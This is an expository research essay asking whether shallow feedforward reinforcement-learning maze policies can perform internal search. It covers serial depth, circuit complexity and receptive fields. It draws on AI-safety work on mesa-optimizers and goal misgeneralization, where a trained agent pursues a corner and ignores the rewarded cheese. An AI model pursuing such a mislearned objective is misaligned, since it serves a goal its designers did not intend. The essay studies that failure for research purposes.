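# Serial depth and internal search in feedforward reinforcement-learning policies

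## What is being asked, and what would count as internal search?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, through rewards. The agent receives an observation of its surroundings, takes an action, and sometimes collects a reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to make actions that led to reward more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. In a maze, for example, it might assign 70 per cent to a step to the right and spread the rest over the other moves, and the agent's action is then drawn from that distribution. A timestep is one round of observing and acting, and an episode is a full run from the starting position to success or a time limit.

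Each layer of a neural network computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the previous layer. A feedforward policy maps the current observation to action probabilities in one pass through its layers and keeps no memory between timesteps, so the same observation always yields the same probabilities. A recurrent policy carries some of its activations from one timestep to the next, so it can begin a calculation at one timestep and finish it several timesteps later, even if the observation has not changed.

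Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computations that must run one after another between input and output. Widening a layer lets it compute more things in parallel, but its units cannot use each other's results without a further layer. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a maze policy with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, whose units each take input from a small patch of the layer below. The policy has no recurrent state, according to an earlier blog post of the same name. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent runs its three layers three times per timestep. That makes nine layer-runs in a row, fewer than the maze policy's 15, but the agent's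 memory lets the tenth run, in the next timestep, continue from where the ninth stopped.

The question is whether a fixed, fairly small number of layers is enough for a feedforward maze policy to search for a route to a target it represents. If not, the policy must rely on spatial heuristics, which are rules that pick a move from visible features, such as the straight-line direction to the target, without working out the route.

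### The Procgen maze

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of simple video games whose levels are generated by a program. In its Maze game, a mouse has to reach a single piece of cheese in a maze of between 3×3 and 25×25 cells. The policy sees the maze from above as a 64×64-pixel image, so each cell of the largest maze is about two and a half pixels wide. The mouse starts at the bottom left and can move in four directions or stay put. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 500 timesteps, according to *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which uses a lightly modified copy of the game.

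The whole game state is visible, and only the mouse moves, so a policy without memory has full information about the situation. Any failure therefore comes from its computation, which makes the game well suited to studying depth.

The generator builds each maze with Kruskal's algorithm. It starts with separate rooms, goes through the walls between them in random order, and removes a wall only if the rooms on either side are not yet connected. It stops when all the rooms are connected. This never creates a loop, because a loop would require removing a wall between two rooms that were already connected. So there is exactly one route between any two cells that doesn't double back. Some related tasks lack this property. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a maze built from randomly placed blocks, which can have several shortest paths, and an optimal policy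 may follow any of them.

When only one route leads to the cheese, each junction has one correct exit, which can depend on distant walls. The cheese may be two cells to the right of the mouse, behind a wall, while the route to it starts to the left. Closing one distant opening and making another can change the correct first step even though nothing near the mouse has changed. A policy that always chooses correctly must therefore combine information from the whole route.

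A policy can reach the cheese without choosing correctly at every junction, because 500 timesteps leave a lot of room for wrong turns. *Colour versus Shape* reduced the task to 5×5 mazes without dead ends, where even an agent acting at random usually reached a goal object before time ran out. Success rates alone are therefore weak evidence of search, especially in small mazes.

Goal misgeneralization happens when a trained system keeps its skills in new situations but directs them at something other than what its designers rewarded. Langosco and colleagues deliberately produced it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by keeping the cheese near the top-right corner during training, a task based on an idea from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. In the strictest version, the cheese was always exactly in the corner, and when the experimenters then moved it to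 random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. The policy that Mini and colleagues later studied was trained with the cheese in a 5×5 region near the corner, and it goes sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

### Two views of what it is to have a goal

On the instrumentalist view, a mouse that keeps running to the corner has the corner as its goal if treating it that way lets us predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. One can guess a chess computer's next move by asking what a sensible player who wanted to win would do, without knowing how the machine works. For the instrumentalist, the success of such guesses is all there is to the computer's wanting to win.

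On the realist view, whether a system has a goal depends on its internal machinery. The standard statement of this view in AI safety is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and its input-output behaviour does not settle the question. In the paper's example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because the search was done by the human who designed it. Image classifiers are generally not optimizers either, although training optimizes them to make few errors.

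A training algorithm is an optimizer under this definition, since it searches through possible network parameters for ones that score well. If the network it finds also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer and the objective that guides its search a mesa-objective. They illustrate such a search with TreeQN, an agent whose designers built a tree search over internal representations of future states into the network. They suggest that an ordinary agent might learn something similar if its network is expressive enough. For the maze policy, whether the network is expressive enough depends partly on its number of layers.

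Hubinger and colleagues also define a system's behavioral objective, which is close to the instrumentalist's notion of a goal. It is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, would recover from the system's actions. Arguably everything has one, but a bottle cap's may be no more than to behave like a bottle cap. Their toy case shows how the two notions can differ. An agent trains in mazes where every door is red, then meets blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If it goes to the red objects, an observer can say that it pursues red things. On the realist view, that is a claim about what the agent uses internally to compare plans, and it could be false even if all the observer's predictions were correct.

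An instrumentalist can ignore the number of layers in a network, because the predictions are equally good or bad whatever the wiring. For a realist, the number of layers could settle the question, since a network with too few layers to run a search cannot have a goal in the realist's sense. The rest of the inquiry therefore uses the realist test as a choice of what to measure. Under this test, which we can call the search criterion, a system has a goal only if it internally generates candidate actions or plans and selects among them by a represented objective. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure for coherent objectives, but they concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

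### Four checks

To apply the criterion to a trained network, one has to break it into things an experiment could find or fail to find.

1. Represented target: some pattern of activations encodes where the goal object is, and changing the pattern changes the action.
2. Candidate plans: the network internally forms possible routes or courses of action, including some that the agent does not take.
3. Evaluation: the network scores these candidates by where they would lead, measured against the represented target.
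4. Causal effect: the winning plan drives the action, so that editing the plan inside the network changes what the agent does.

A mouse is at a junction with two open exits. A program that searches could spread outward from each exit, cell by cell, until one branch reaches the cheese, and then step through that exit. The two branches are the candidates, the cheese is the target, and reaching it is the evaluation. A second program steps through whichever exit points more nearly at the cheese. It also represents a target that affects its action, and it gives each exit a score, but it never computes where an exit leads. If giving each exit a score counted as comparing candidates, every policy network would be searching, because every policy network assigns a number to each available action. The main thing that separates search from a spatial heuristic is the third check's requirement that candidates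 be scored by their consequences.

Bush and colleagues reached a similar list from planning research. Researchers had usually reserved the word "planning" for agents that consult an explicit world model, a component that simulates the environment, as in the game-playing system MuZero. Bush and colleagues relaxed this definition because they studied a model-free agent, which has no such component. Under their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans (sequences of potential future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by those plans when it acts. The agent can make the predictions in any way. These three conditions match the last three checks. The represented target comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who require an explicit objective. It is a separate check because a network can have a target without having any plans.

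Bush and colleagues test the conditions on this list in a fixed order. They first guess which concepts a planner would need and train simple linear classifiers, called linear probes, to read those concepts from the network's activations. A probe might succeed by working out the answer from the raw board, so they also train baseline probes that see only the observation, and credit the network with a concept if the probes on its activations do far better. Next they look for signs that the plan takes shape and improves, such as the agent dropping a bad route. Finally they alter the plan inside the network and see whether the agent follows the altered version. Their Sokoban agent met all three conditions. For the maze policy, Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that track the cheese and could partly redirect the mouse by editing them, which bears on the first condition but does not settle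 the second or third.

A negative result needs more care than a positive one because probes can detect only concepts that someone thought to look for, in a form a linear classifier can read. A failed probe for routes would therefore make search less likely but not rule it out. An argument from serial depth, if it works, avoids this weakness because it limits what any algorithm in the network could do, including those nobody has thought of.

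### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, the AI alignment theorist Abram Demski argued that the word "optimizer" covers two different kinds of process. A selection process can try many options and get feedback on each before it outputs one, and only that final output counts. His main example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that generates one candidate solution after another and keeps improving on them. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets a single path through the world and has to steer as it goes, so every decision counts and changes which options remain.

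By this division the mouse is a controller whatever its network does, because it walks one path per episode. The realist's question is whether the controller contains a selection process. Demski gives an example of each case. A chess program is a controller because it has only one chance to play each game well, but it picks each move by explicitly searching over many possible moves. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and still steer by formula, without search, though Demski is not sure how actual missiles work. Such a missile passes the first check above and fails the second, and a maze policy might well do the same.

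In a later post, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski applies the division to learned systems. A mesa-searcher is a trained network that runs an internal optimization algorithm. For example, a maze network might learn to trace branches until one reaches the cheese. A mesa-controller is any trained network that steers effectively toward an objective, so the term includes mesa-searchers as well as a maze network that learned to drift up and to the right. Richard Ngo pointed out that the wider term covers any highly competent policy. Demski accepted that the definition should also require that the system not be totally myopic, but he left open exactly what that means.

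Demski also doubts that search has a sharp boundary. He describes a continuum that runs from brute-force search over a large space of strategies, through search with clever shortcuts, to methods such as binary search, which exploit a problem's structure but still iterate over possibilities. Next come methods like calculus, which compute a solution directly, then decision trees, and finally lookup tables. He proposes drawing no line, since he wants a definition that covers all of these. Deciding whether a network searches does require a line, and the second and third checks put it between methods that iterate over possibilities and methods that go straight to an answer. Some algorithms will fall close to that line. For example, a network could block off dead ends one by one until only the correct route remains, without ever comparing two complete routes. This still counts as search, because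 the network discards branches based on where they lead.

### The argument under test

The suspicion that shallow maze policies do not search rests on a short argument:

1. Searching for a route takes many steps that have to follow one another.
2. A shallow feedforward policy has few such steps in one pass.
3. So a shallow feedforward policy probably does not search.

"Many" and "few" must be measured in the same unit, here maze cells along the route. The argument could hold for a winding route across a 25×25 maze but fail when the cheese is four steps away.

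The claim that search takes many successive steps is about mazes and algorithms, so it can be tested without a trained network by asking how many serial steps solving a maze requires and whether parallel work can reduce that number. Whether the Procgen policy has few steps available depends on how far its layers can carry information in one pass, and experiments that vary the depth of trained maze networks show whether that limit matters in practice. The conclusion also needs evidence from inside the networks about what the cheese-seeking policy computes and how it compares with the recurrent Sokoban agent, which plays better when given time to think. A deeper feedforward Sokoban network and feedforward chess networks could show that a single pass sometimes leaves room for looking ahead. Another possible challenge to the conclusion is that the mouse acts many times per episode, with a new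 pass at each timestep, so steps that don't fit in one pass might be spread over several.

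## How many serial steps does solving a maze take?

The Procgen generator builds a full-size maze of 25×25 cells from 169 rooms in a 13×13 grid. The cell between two neighbouring rooms is either a wall or an opening, so going from one room to the next takes two moves. Since the maze has no loops, exactly 168 openings connect the rooms. A route from the bottom-left room to the top-right room passes through at least 24 openings, so it takes at least 48 moves. The generator could by chance produce a single corridor that winds through every room, and the mouse would then need 336 moves to get from corner to corner.

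A program that plans its route through a maze in advance does not need one serial step of computation for each move. But even with unlimited parallel processors, and even if it only has to output the correct next move, it needs successive rounds of computation because some calculations depend on the results of others. The number of rounds depends on the algorithm.

### Spreading a wave and filling dead ends

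The most obvious parallel method marks the cheese's cell and then, in each round, marks every open cell next to a marked one. When the marks reach the mouse, the neighbouring cell they came from is the correct next step, because only one route exists. Each round takes little computation, since each cell's update depends only on itself and its four neighbours. But the number of rounds equals the length of the route, which is at least 48 from corner to corner and 336 in the snaking corridor.

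Dead-end filling removes wrong paths instead. In each round, the algorithm walls up every open cell that has only one open neighbour, except the mouse's and the cheese's. Every dead branch shrinks from its tip by one cell per round, until only the route is left. The number of rounds therefore equals the length of the longest dead branch, whatever the distance to the cheese. The snaking corridor needs no rounds if the mouse and the cheese are at its two ends, because it has no dead branches. In a maze whose route runs straight up the left edge and along the top, the other 144 rooms can form one dead branch, which takes 288 rounds to fill even though the cheese is only 48 moves away.

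A program could run both methods at once and stop as soon as either the wave arrives or all the wrong exits have closed. This helps in many mazes, but not all. If the mouse is in the middle of the snaking corridor and the cheese is at one end, the cheese is 168 moves away and the wrong branch is 168 cells long.

### Merging blocks and squaring a table

Both methods pass information only between neighbouring cells. A faster method has to combine facts about distant parts of the maze directly. One way is to cut the maze into blocks and record, for each block, only what matters to the rest of the maze: which openings on its border connect to each other inside it, and which connect to the mouse or the cheese. The blocks start as single rooms, whose openings all connect. Each merge then combines four neighbouring blocks into one with twice the side, without retracing the corridors inside them.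 The side grows from 1 room to 2, 4, 8 and 16, so four merges are enough for a side of 13 rooms.

A merge takes more than one step because a route can cross back and forth between blocks. In the last merge, the four blocks meet along 26 possible openings, and the route might use many of them. Finding which openings connect is itself a small maze problem with 28 places (the openings, the mouse and the cheese). The quickest way to solve it is to square a table of which places connect, and this method also works on the whole maze at once.

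To do this for the whole maze, number the rooms from 1 to 169 and draw up a table M with a row and a column for each, which makes 28,561 entries. The entry M(i, j) is 1 if i and j are the same room or share an opening, and 0 otherwise. Then compute a new table by this rule:

M₂(i, j) = 1 if there is a room k with M(i, k) = 1 and M(k, j) = 1.

The table M shows which rooms lie within one link of each other. Multiplying M by itself as a matrix, with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition, gives a table of which rooms lie within two links. Each further squaring doubles the distance covered. Five squarings cover 32 links, enough for the shortest possible corner-to-corner route of 24. The longest possible route has 168 links and needs eight squarings, which cover 256. Each squaring checks 169 possible intermediate rooms for each of the table's 28,561 entries, which takes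 about 4.8 million products.

The finished table does not yet give the next move, because all rooms in a maze connect and every exit leads to the cheese if the mouse may turn back. The program therefore has to delete the mouse's room from the table before it starts squaring. Only one neighbouring room then still connects to the cheese, and the mouse should go there. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) separates two similar questions for a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that picks the next place to visit in a search. A neighbour may be within a certain number of steps of the goal without being the nearest one to it.

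| Method | Rounds for a 48-move route | Rounds for a 336-move route | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 48 | 336 | Each cell and its four neighbours |
| Dead-end filling | Up to 288 | 0 | Each cell and its four neighbours |
| Merging blocks | 4 merges of up to 5 squarings each | The same | About 22,000 products per squaring in the last merge |
| Squaring the whole table | 5 | 8 | About 4.8 million products |

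Squaring reduces depth by increasing width. A wave needs up to 336 rounds with a few operations per cell, while squaring needs eight rounds with millions of products in each. Merging blocks is in between, with more rounds than plain squaring but much less work in each.

### The formal definition of serial depth

These rounds differ in size. Each entry in a squaring combines 169 products, while a round of the wave combines five marks. Comparing them fairly requires a smallest unit of computation. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose one in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They wanted to know how much reasoning a language model can do without writing it down. They did not count layers because it is unclear what a layer is. For example, a normalization step could count as its own layer or as part of another.

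They describe a network as a circuit of gates instead. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. For a network that has S parameters and computes the function f, the serial depth is

Depth(f) = the minimum, over all circuits C that compute f and whose size is polynomial in S, of the longest path in C.

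Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of serial steps between two points that a person could read, such as the words a language model writes as it reasons. A maze policy produces nothing readable between the image and the action, so its opaque serial depth in one pass equals its serial depth.

Since each gate takes at most two numbers, combining n numbers takes log₂ n levels, rounded up. A squaring therefore takes one level for the products and eight to combine 169 of them, so eight squarings take 72 levels. Each round of the wave takes four levels, three to combine five marks and one to check that the cell is open. The wave therefore takes 192 levels for the 48-move route and 1,344 for the 336-move route, so the squaring circuit is much shallower even in this stricter unit.

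A network can have a large serial depth and still be unable to follow a long corridor, because many levels of gates may move information only a short distance. For example, a convolutional layer that combines a 3×3 patch across 32 channels adds up 288 products for each output. The multiplication, addition and activation function together take 11 levels, but they move information only one position across the image.

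The limit on circuit size is essential because without it a circuit could store the right answer for every possible input. If each room outside the top row and the right-hand column opens either upward or to the right, every combination of choices gives a different loop-free maze. There are therefore at least 2¹⁴⁴ mazes, or about 2×10⁴³. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) replace the polynomial limit with a fixed one of 10²⁶ gates, where a gate can be any function of two 32-bit values. This cap would rule out a table of every answer but leave plenty of room for the squaring circuit. They also note that complexity theorists doubt there is a good general way to trade a modest amount of width for less depth. Finding routes in a maze is one of the special cases where such a trade exists.

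The definition applies to the function a network computes, so a 15-layer policy that only follows the straight-line direction to the cheese could have a small serial depth. Finding the shallowest circuit for a given network is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues compute upper bounds by constructing one circuit and measuring its depth. An upper bound limits the serial computation a network has available, but showing that a shallow network cannot search also requires a lower bound on the depth needed to solve the maze. The squaring circuit shows that this depth is at most a few dozen levels, so the strict argument from depth is weaker than it would be if solving the maze required a wave to spread cell by cell. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that real systems are often far less efficient than the theoretical optimum, and they suggest that it may be prudent to count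 only "natural" circuits when practical decisions depend on the measure. It is doubtful that squaring is natural for a convolutional network, since its layers read small patches.

### Why mazes are easy and Sokoban is hard

Complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, and it explains why such shallow circuits can solve mazes. The explanation starts with how little memory the task requires. Someone who walks through a loop-free maze with their right hand on the wall visits every room and returns to the start, and needs to remember only where they are and which way they are going. The 13×13 maze has 336 combinations of position and direction, two for each opening between rooms, so nine bits are enough to record one. The memory needed grows only as the logarithm of the number of rooms.

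In a maze with loops, the walker could circle forever, and whether logarithmic memory would still be enough was a long-standing question. Omer Reingold proved in *Undirected Connectivity in Log-Space* (2008) that it is enough for any graph (a set of points, called nodes, with links between them) whose links work in both directions.

A program with little memory can be in only a few situations, so a circuit can skip ahead. The circuit first lists the situation that follows each of the 336 possible ones. Looking up each successor's successor gives a list for two steps ahead, then four, and so on. Nine rounds cover 512 steps, more than the whole tour. If the walk stops whenever it reaches the cheese or returns to the mouse's room, the final list shows whether the cheese lies beyond each exit. Each round takes about 113,000 comparisons, roughly a fortieth of the work of squaring the room table.

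The same reasoning applies to any problem that needs only logarithmic memory. Such problems have circuits of polynomial size whose depth grows as the logarithm of the input size if gates can take many inputs, or as the square of that logarithm if gates take two. A maze can therefore have many more rooms without needing a much deeper circuit.

Planning in general is harder than solving a maze. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning, in which an action can have several possible outcomes. Programs can solve these planning problems in polynomial time, but under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits of reasonable size cannot. A maze is easier because each move has one known result, so solving it only requires working out which places connect.

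Sokoban is harder than a maze. The state of a maze is the mouse's position, but a Sokoban state also includes the position of every box, and a box pushed into a corner stays there. A board with 50 open squares and four boxes has about 10.6 million arrangements, and squaring a table over them once would take more than 10²¹ products. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) cites Joseph Culberson's 1997 proof that Sokoban on boards of any size is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes, and a complete problem is as hard as any of them. Unless a widely held conjecture is false, no circuit of polynomial size, however deep, solves every Sokoban board. The theorem does not rule out a network that solves every board of the small, fixed size used in experiments,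 but it makes a general shortcut like the one for mazes unlikely.

### What theory shows about neural networks

Mao and colleagues worked out what size of network can solve a given planning problem. They studied relational neural networks, such as graph neural networks and transformers, which represent objects and the relations between them and can accept any number of objects. A network's depth is its number of layers, and its breadth is the number of objects it represents jointly. Their construction works backward from the goal, finding an action that could achieve it and then what must be true before that action. If each layer takes one step back, the number of layers grows with the length of the plan.

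A network can be shallower if a simple rule chooses the right subgoal without search and each goal splits into several subgoals, because the network can then work on the subgoals in parallel. With b subgoals at each split, a plan of T steps needs a number of layers that grows as log_b T. A maze route does not split this way, because reaching a room requires only reaching the room before it. The subgoals form a chain as long as the route, so this construction does not reduce the depth.

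Of the six standard problems they analyzed, only Gripper has constant depth, because its agent can go directly from any room to any other and doesn't have to find a path. Four others, including stacking blocks and delivering packages, have constant breadth, but their depth grows with the number of objects. Sokoban needs unbounded depth and breadth because no simple rule determines which box to move first when several block the way.

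Mao and colleagues claim that a constant-depth network can find a path in any acyclic maze, meaning any maze without loops. The claim depends on a right-hand walk first turning the maze into a single sequence of its openings. If the two ends of that sequence are joined to form a ring, everything beyond a given exit occupies one unbroken run, and a few comparisons can determine whether the cheese's position falls within it. The result therefore applies to a network that receives the sequence as input. A policy that sees only an image must do the serial work of computing the sequence itself. A plain walk takes 336 room-to-room steps, although the doubling method above can shorten it.

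In each layer of a transformer, a mechanism called attention lets every position read information from every other position. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) use a transformer to carry out the squaring method with two layers per doubling, plus 18 layers of bookkeeping. A graph of 169 nodes would need 34 layers and 169³ (about 4.8 million) blank input positions as working space, one for each product. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, they prove that extra width cannot make up for fixed depth unless the width grows faster than any polynomial.

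In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) study a simplified transformer in which each layer multiplies three copies of the current table instead of two, so the distance it covers triples instead of doubling. With L layers, it can decide whether two nodes connect in any graph where connected nodes are at most 3ᴸ links apart. Three layers would cover the 24 links of the shortest corner-to-corner route, and five would cover 168. They also prove that this limit is exact when the weights are nonnegative, because every such network fails on some graph with a distance of 3ᴸ + 1.

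*Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. It finds that a fixed number of attention layers can decide connectivity with a width that grows only slightly faster than the number of nodes. The construction gathers a compressed description of the whole graph at one position, where a conventional feedforward block solves the problem. The analysis allows this block to compute any function, so the serial steps move into a part of the network whose depth it does not count. Measuring depth in gates would include them. For narrower transformers, the claim that a logarithmic number of layers is needed rests on an unproven conjecture.

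These constructions all start from a list or table of links and use attention, which lets distant positions exchange information in one layer. The Procgen policy has to extract the corridors from pixels, and each of its 15 convolutional layers passes information only between nearby positions, so these layer counts do not apply to it.

### Whether training finds the circuit

A proof that some setting of a network's weights solves mazes does not show whether training will find that setting. Experiments on trained networks have had mixed results. In 2023, Mao and colleagues trained policies to find paths in graphs of up to 10 cities and tested them on larger ones. A policy with three layers succeeded every time with 10 cities but only 23 per cent of the time with 50. A policy that could repeat its layers more often on larger graphs succeeded every time at all sizes. In their block-stacking task,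 a shallow network and one whose depth grew with the problem both always succeeded with 50 blocks. The shallow network took 15.7 moves on average, and the other took 3.5. The shallow network could succeed because even dropping blocks on the table at random eventually works.

In a later experiment, training did find something close to an efficient construction. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track the result of a long series of shuffles of five items, which a network can do by merging neighbouring shuffles in pairs, much as it could merge blocks of a maze. They used between 6 and 24 layers and 100 million training sequences. Each doubling of the length that the best models could handle took about 4.8 more layers, compared with four in the theoretical construction. Adding width helped far less. In six-layer models, doubling the width let them handle only about seven more shuffles.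 However, the models received the correct answer after every shuffle during training, which is much more feedback than a maze policy gets from a single reward at the end of a successful episode.

Ye and colleagues show how a network can fail to learn a solution that it could represent. They trained standard two-layer transformers to decide which nodes are connected in random graphs of 20 nodes. The models were nearly perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but they got almost no graphs entirely right when the graphs were made of two separate chains of ten nodes. The longest path in those chains has nine links, which two layers can handle. The models had learned to predict that two nodes are connected if both have many links, a rule that usually works on random graphs but fails on chains.

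Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the training data. Training on graphs whose distances are within the network's capacity favors the real algorithm, while training on larger graphs favors the shortcut, because the network can't solve those graphs with the algorithm. When they removed the graphs that were too large, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the algorithm. If convolutional maze policies respond to training in the same way, a training set full of mazes too large for them to search would lead them to use spatial heuristics even in mazes small enough to search. The experiments used transformers on random graphs. Whether the same thing happens in Procgen depends on how far the policy's layers can carry information.

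## How far can the Procgen policy network carry information in one pass?

The maze policy uses the IMPALA ResNet, a network with 15 convolutional layers in three downsampling blocks. The original version, introduced by Espeholt and colleagues in 2018, also had recurrent components. Langosco and colleagues left those out, according to the appendix of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They built on *train procgen pytorch*, a public codebase that has supported recurrent policies since September 2020, but their settings list no LSTM (a common type of recurrent layer) and no stacking of past frames.

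### From pixels to an action

A convolutional layer works on a grid of positions, each holding a list of numbers, one per channel. The layer computes the numbers at each position as weighted sums over a 3×3 patch of the previous grid, across all channels, using the same weights everywhere. Information therefore moves at most one position per layer, in any of eight directions.

Each of the three blocks starts with a convolution. A max-pooling layer then keeps the largest value in each 3×3 patch, moving two positions at a time, which halves the side of the grid. Two residual blocks follow. Each has two convolutions, and the network adds their result to the residual block's input, so early information such as the position of a wall can pass through unchanged. Before each of these convolutions, the network sets negative numbers to zero, which lets the layers compute more than weighted sums. Each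 of the three main blocks has five convolutions in total, and they shrink the 64×64 image to grids of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8.

After the third block, the network puts all the numbers from the 8×8 grid into a single list. A fully connected layer then computes 256 weighted sums of the whole list. The policy head turns these into scores for Procgen's 15 actions, 11 of which do nothing in Maze, and the scores become probabilities. A second head, which predicts future reward during training, shares the convolutional layers.

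These patch sizes and strides come from duo_ai, a separate PyTorch implementation of the IMPALA design, and they fit what others report about the maze policy. By default, the three blocks in duo_ai have 16, 32 and 32 channels, multiplied by a scaling factor. Mini and colleagues report 128 channels on a 16×16 grid in the second block, which is four times the default. With 64, 128 and 128 channels, the network has 3.65 million parameters, close to the 3.5 million they give. The two figures agree if their "million" means 2²⁰. The dense layer alone has about 2.1 million parameters, more than all 15 convolutions together.

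### The receptive field

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can influence it. Every 3×3 layer, whether it convolves or pools, widens this region by one grid step on each side, and a grid step covers more pixels after each pooling:

R_after = R_before + 2s,

where s is the number of image pixels between neighbouring positions on the grid that the layer reads.

The first convolution and the first pooling operate at full resolution (s = 1), so the receptive field grows from 1 pixel to 3 and then 5. The four residual convolutions that follow have s = 2 and add 4 pixels each, which brings it to 21. In the second block, a convolution and a pooling at s = 2 bring it to 29, and four convolutions at s = 4 bring it to 61. In the third block, a convolution and a pooling at s = 4 add 8 pixels each, and four convolutions at s = 8 add 16 each, for a total of 141.

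One maze cell is 2.56 pixels wide, and smaller mazes keep this scale because the game pads them to fill the 25×25 grid.

| Point in the network | Grid | Convolutions so far | Receptive field (pixels) | Reach to each side (cells) | Width of one position (cells) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first pooling | 32×32 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| End of block 1 | 32×32 | 5 | 21 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| After the second pooling | 16×16 | 6 | 29 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
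| Cheese channels | 16×16 | 8 | 45 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| End of block 2 | 16×16 | 10 | 61 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
| After the third pooling | 8×8 | 11 | 77 | 14.8 | 3.1 |
| End of block 3 | 8×8 | 15 | 141 | 27.3 | 3.1 |

The final units form an 8×8 grid, and each has a receptive field that extends 70 pixels to each side. The image is 64 pixels wide, so even the units at the edge of the grid can respond to every pixel. If the policy fails to search, the reason is not that its receptive field is too small.

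A unit's receptive field contains every pixel that can influence it. The effective receptive field is the smaller region whose pixels have a noticeable influence. The two differ because far more paths through the network lead to the middle of the field than to its edge. Along one axis, a signal passes through 18 layers (15 convolutions and three poolings), and in each it can shift left, stay or shift right. That makes 3¹⁸ paths, or about 387 million, and only one leads to the farthest pixel on each side. If all weights were equal and there were no shortcuts around the residual blocks, a unit's sensitivity would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 16 pixels, or six cells. Roughly 95 per cent of the paths would then start within 32 pixels of the unit's centre, while opposite corners of the largest maze are 61 pixels apart along each axis. The shortcuts narrow the curve further,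 because a signal that takes one does not shift.

This estimate applies to a network whose weights are all about the same size. Training can strengthen the paths that lead outward, so the trained policy's effective field has to be measured. The usual method is to compute how strongly a small change in each pixel would change a unit's output. Langosco and colleagues made such maps for an agent's reward prediction in CoinRun, another Procgen game, to see whether the coin or the end wall affected the prediction more. The same calculation on units near the mouse would show how far away a wall can be and still affect them.

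### The path-length budget

The network can have access to a distant wall without working out how it connects to everything in between. The path-length budget is the number of maze cells along a route that information can cross by local steps in one forward pass. In the wave method, for example, each convolution can move a mark one position.

On the 32×32 grid this works well, because a position is narrower than a cell and corridors stay separate from the walls beside them. After the second pooling a position is 1.6 cells wide, so it can cover parts of both a corridor and the wall next to it. By the end of the second pooling, information can travel 14 pixels, or 5.5 cells (4.7 without the pooling step). The remaining layers add 56 pixels, or about 22 cells, on grids coarser than the maze, for a total reach of about 27 cells.

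The usable budget is probably below 5.5 cells, because the first layers also have to find the walls and the cheese. Cells average 2.56 pixels wide, so some are two pixels wide in the image and others three, and shrinking the image can erase thin shapes. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* found that shrinking the image from 512×512 to 64×64 made a yellow line, the goal object in that version of the game, invisible about half the time, and a gem about 20 per cent of the time. A deeper network can't recover an object that is missing from its input, though walls survive the shrinking better because they fill whole cells.

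In a maze of n×n cells, the route from the bottom-left corner to the top-right takes at least 2(n − 1) moves. The 5.5 cells are enough for a 3×3 maze, which needs four moves, but not for a 5×5 maze, which needs at least eight. The whole reach of 27 cells would cover the shortest possible route in mazes up to 13×13, which takes 24 moves, but the largest mazes need at least 48.

This comparison slightly underestimates the network's reach. The mouse moves in four directions, but a 3×3 patch includes the diagonals, so on a perfect staircase that turns at every room, one convolution could carry a mark past a corner and cover two moves. For such a route the two budgets double to about 11 and 54 moves, and the second exceeds 48. But a random maze hardly ever contains a staircase that long, and the diagonals help very little where a corridor doubles back.

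The budget also depends on how many pixels wide each cell is. *Colour versus Shape* removed the padding from its simplified 5×5 mazes, so each cell was 12.8 pixels wide, and even the network's coarsest grid, at 8×8, was finer than the maze. All 15 convolutions could then spread marks from cell to cell, over the same total of 5.5 cells. The trained agents needed four steps on average to reach a goal, so most of their routes were short enough for the network to trace. Their success is therefore weak evidence that the network can trace routes in the padded 25×25 game.

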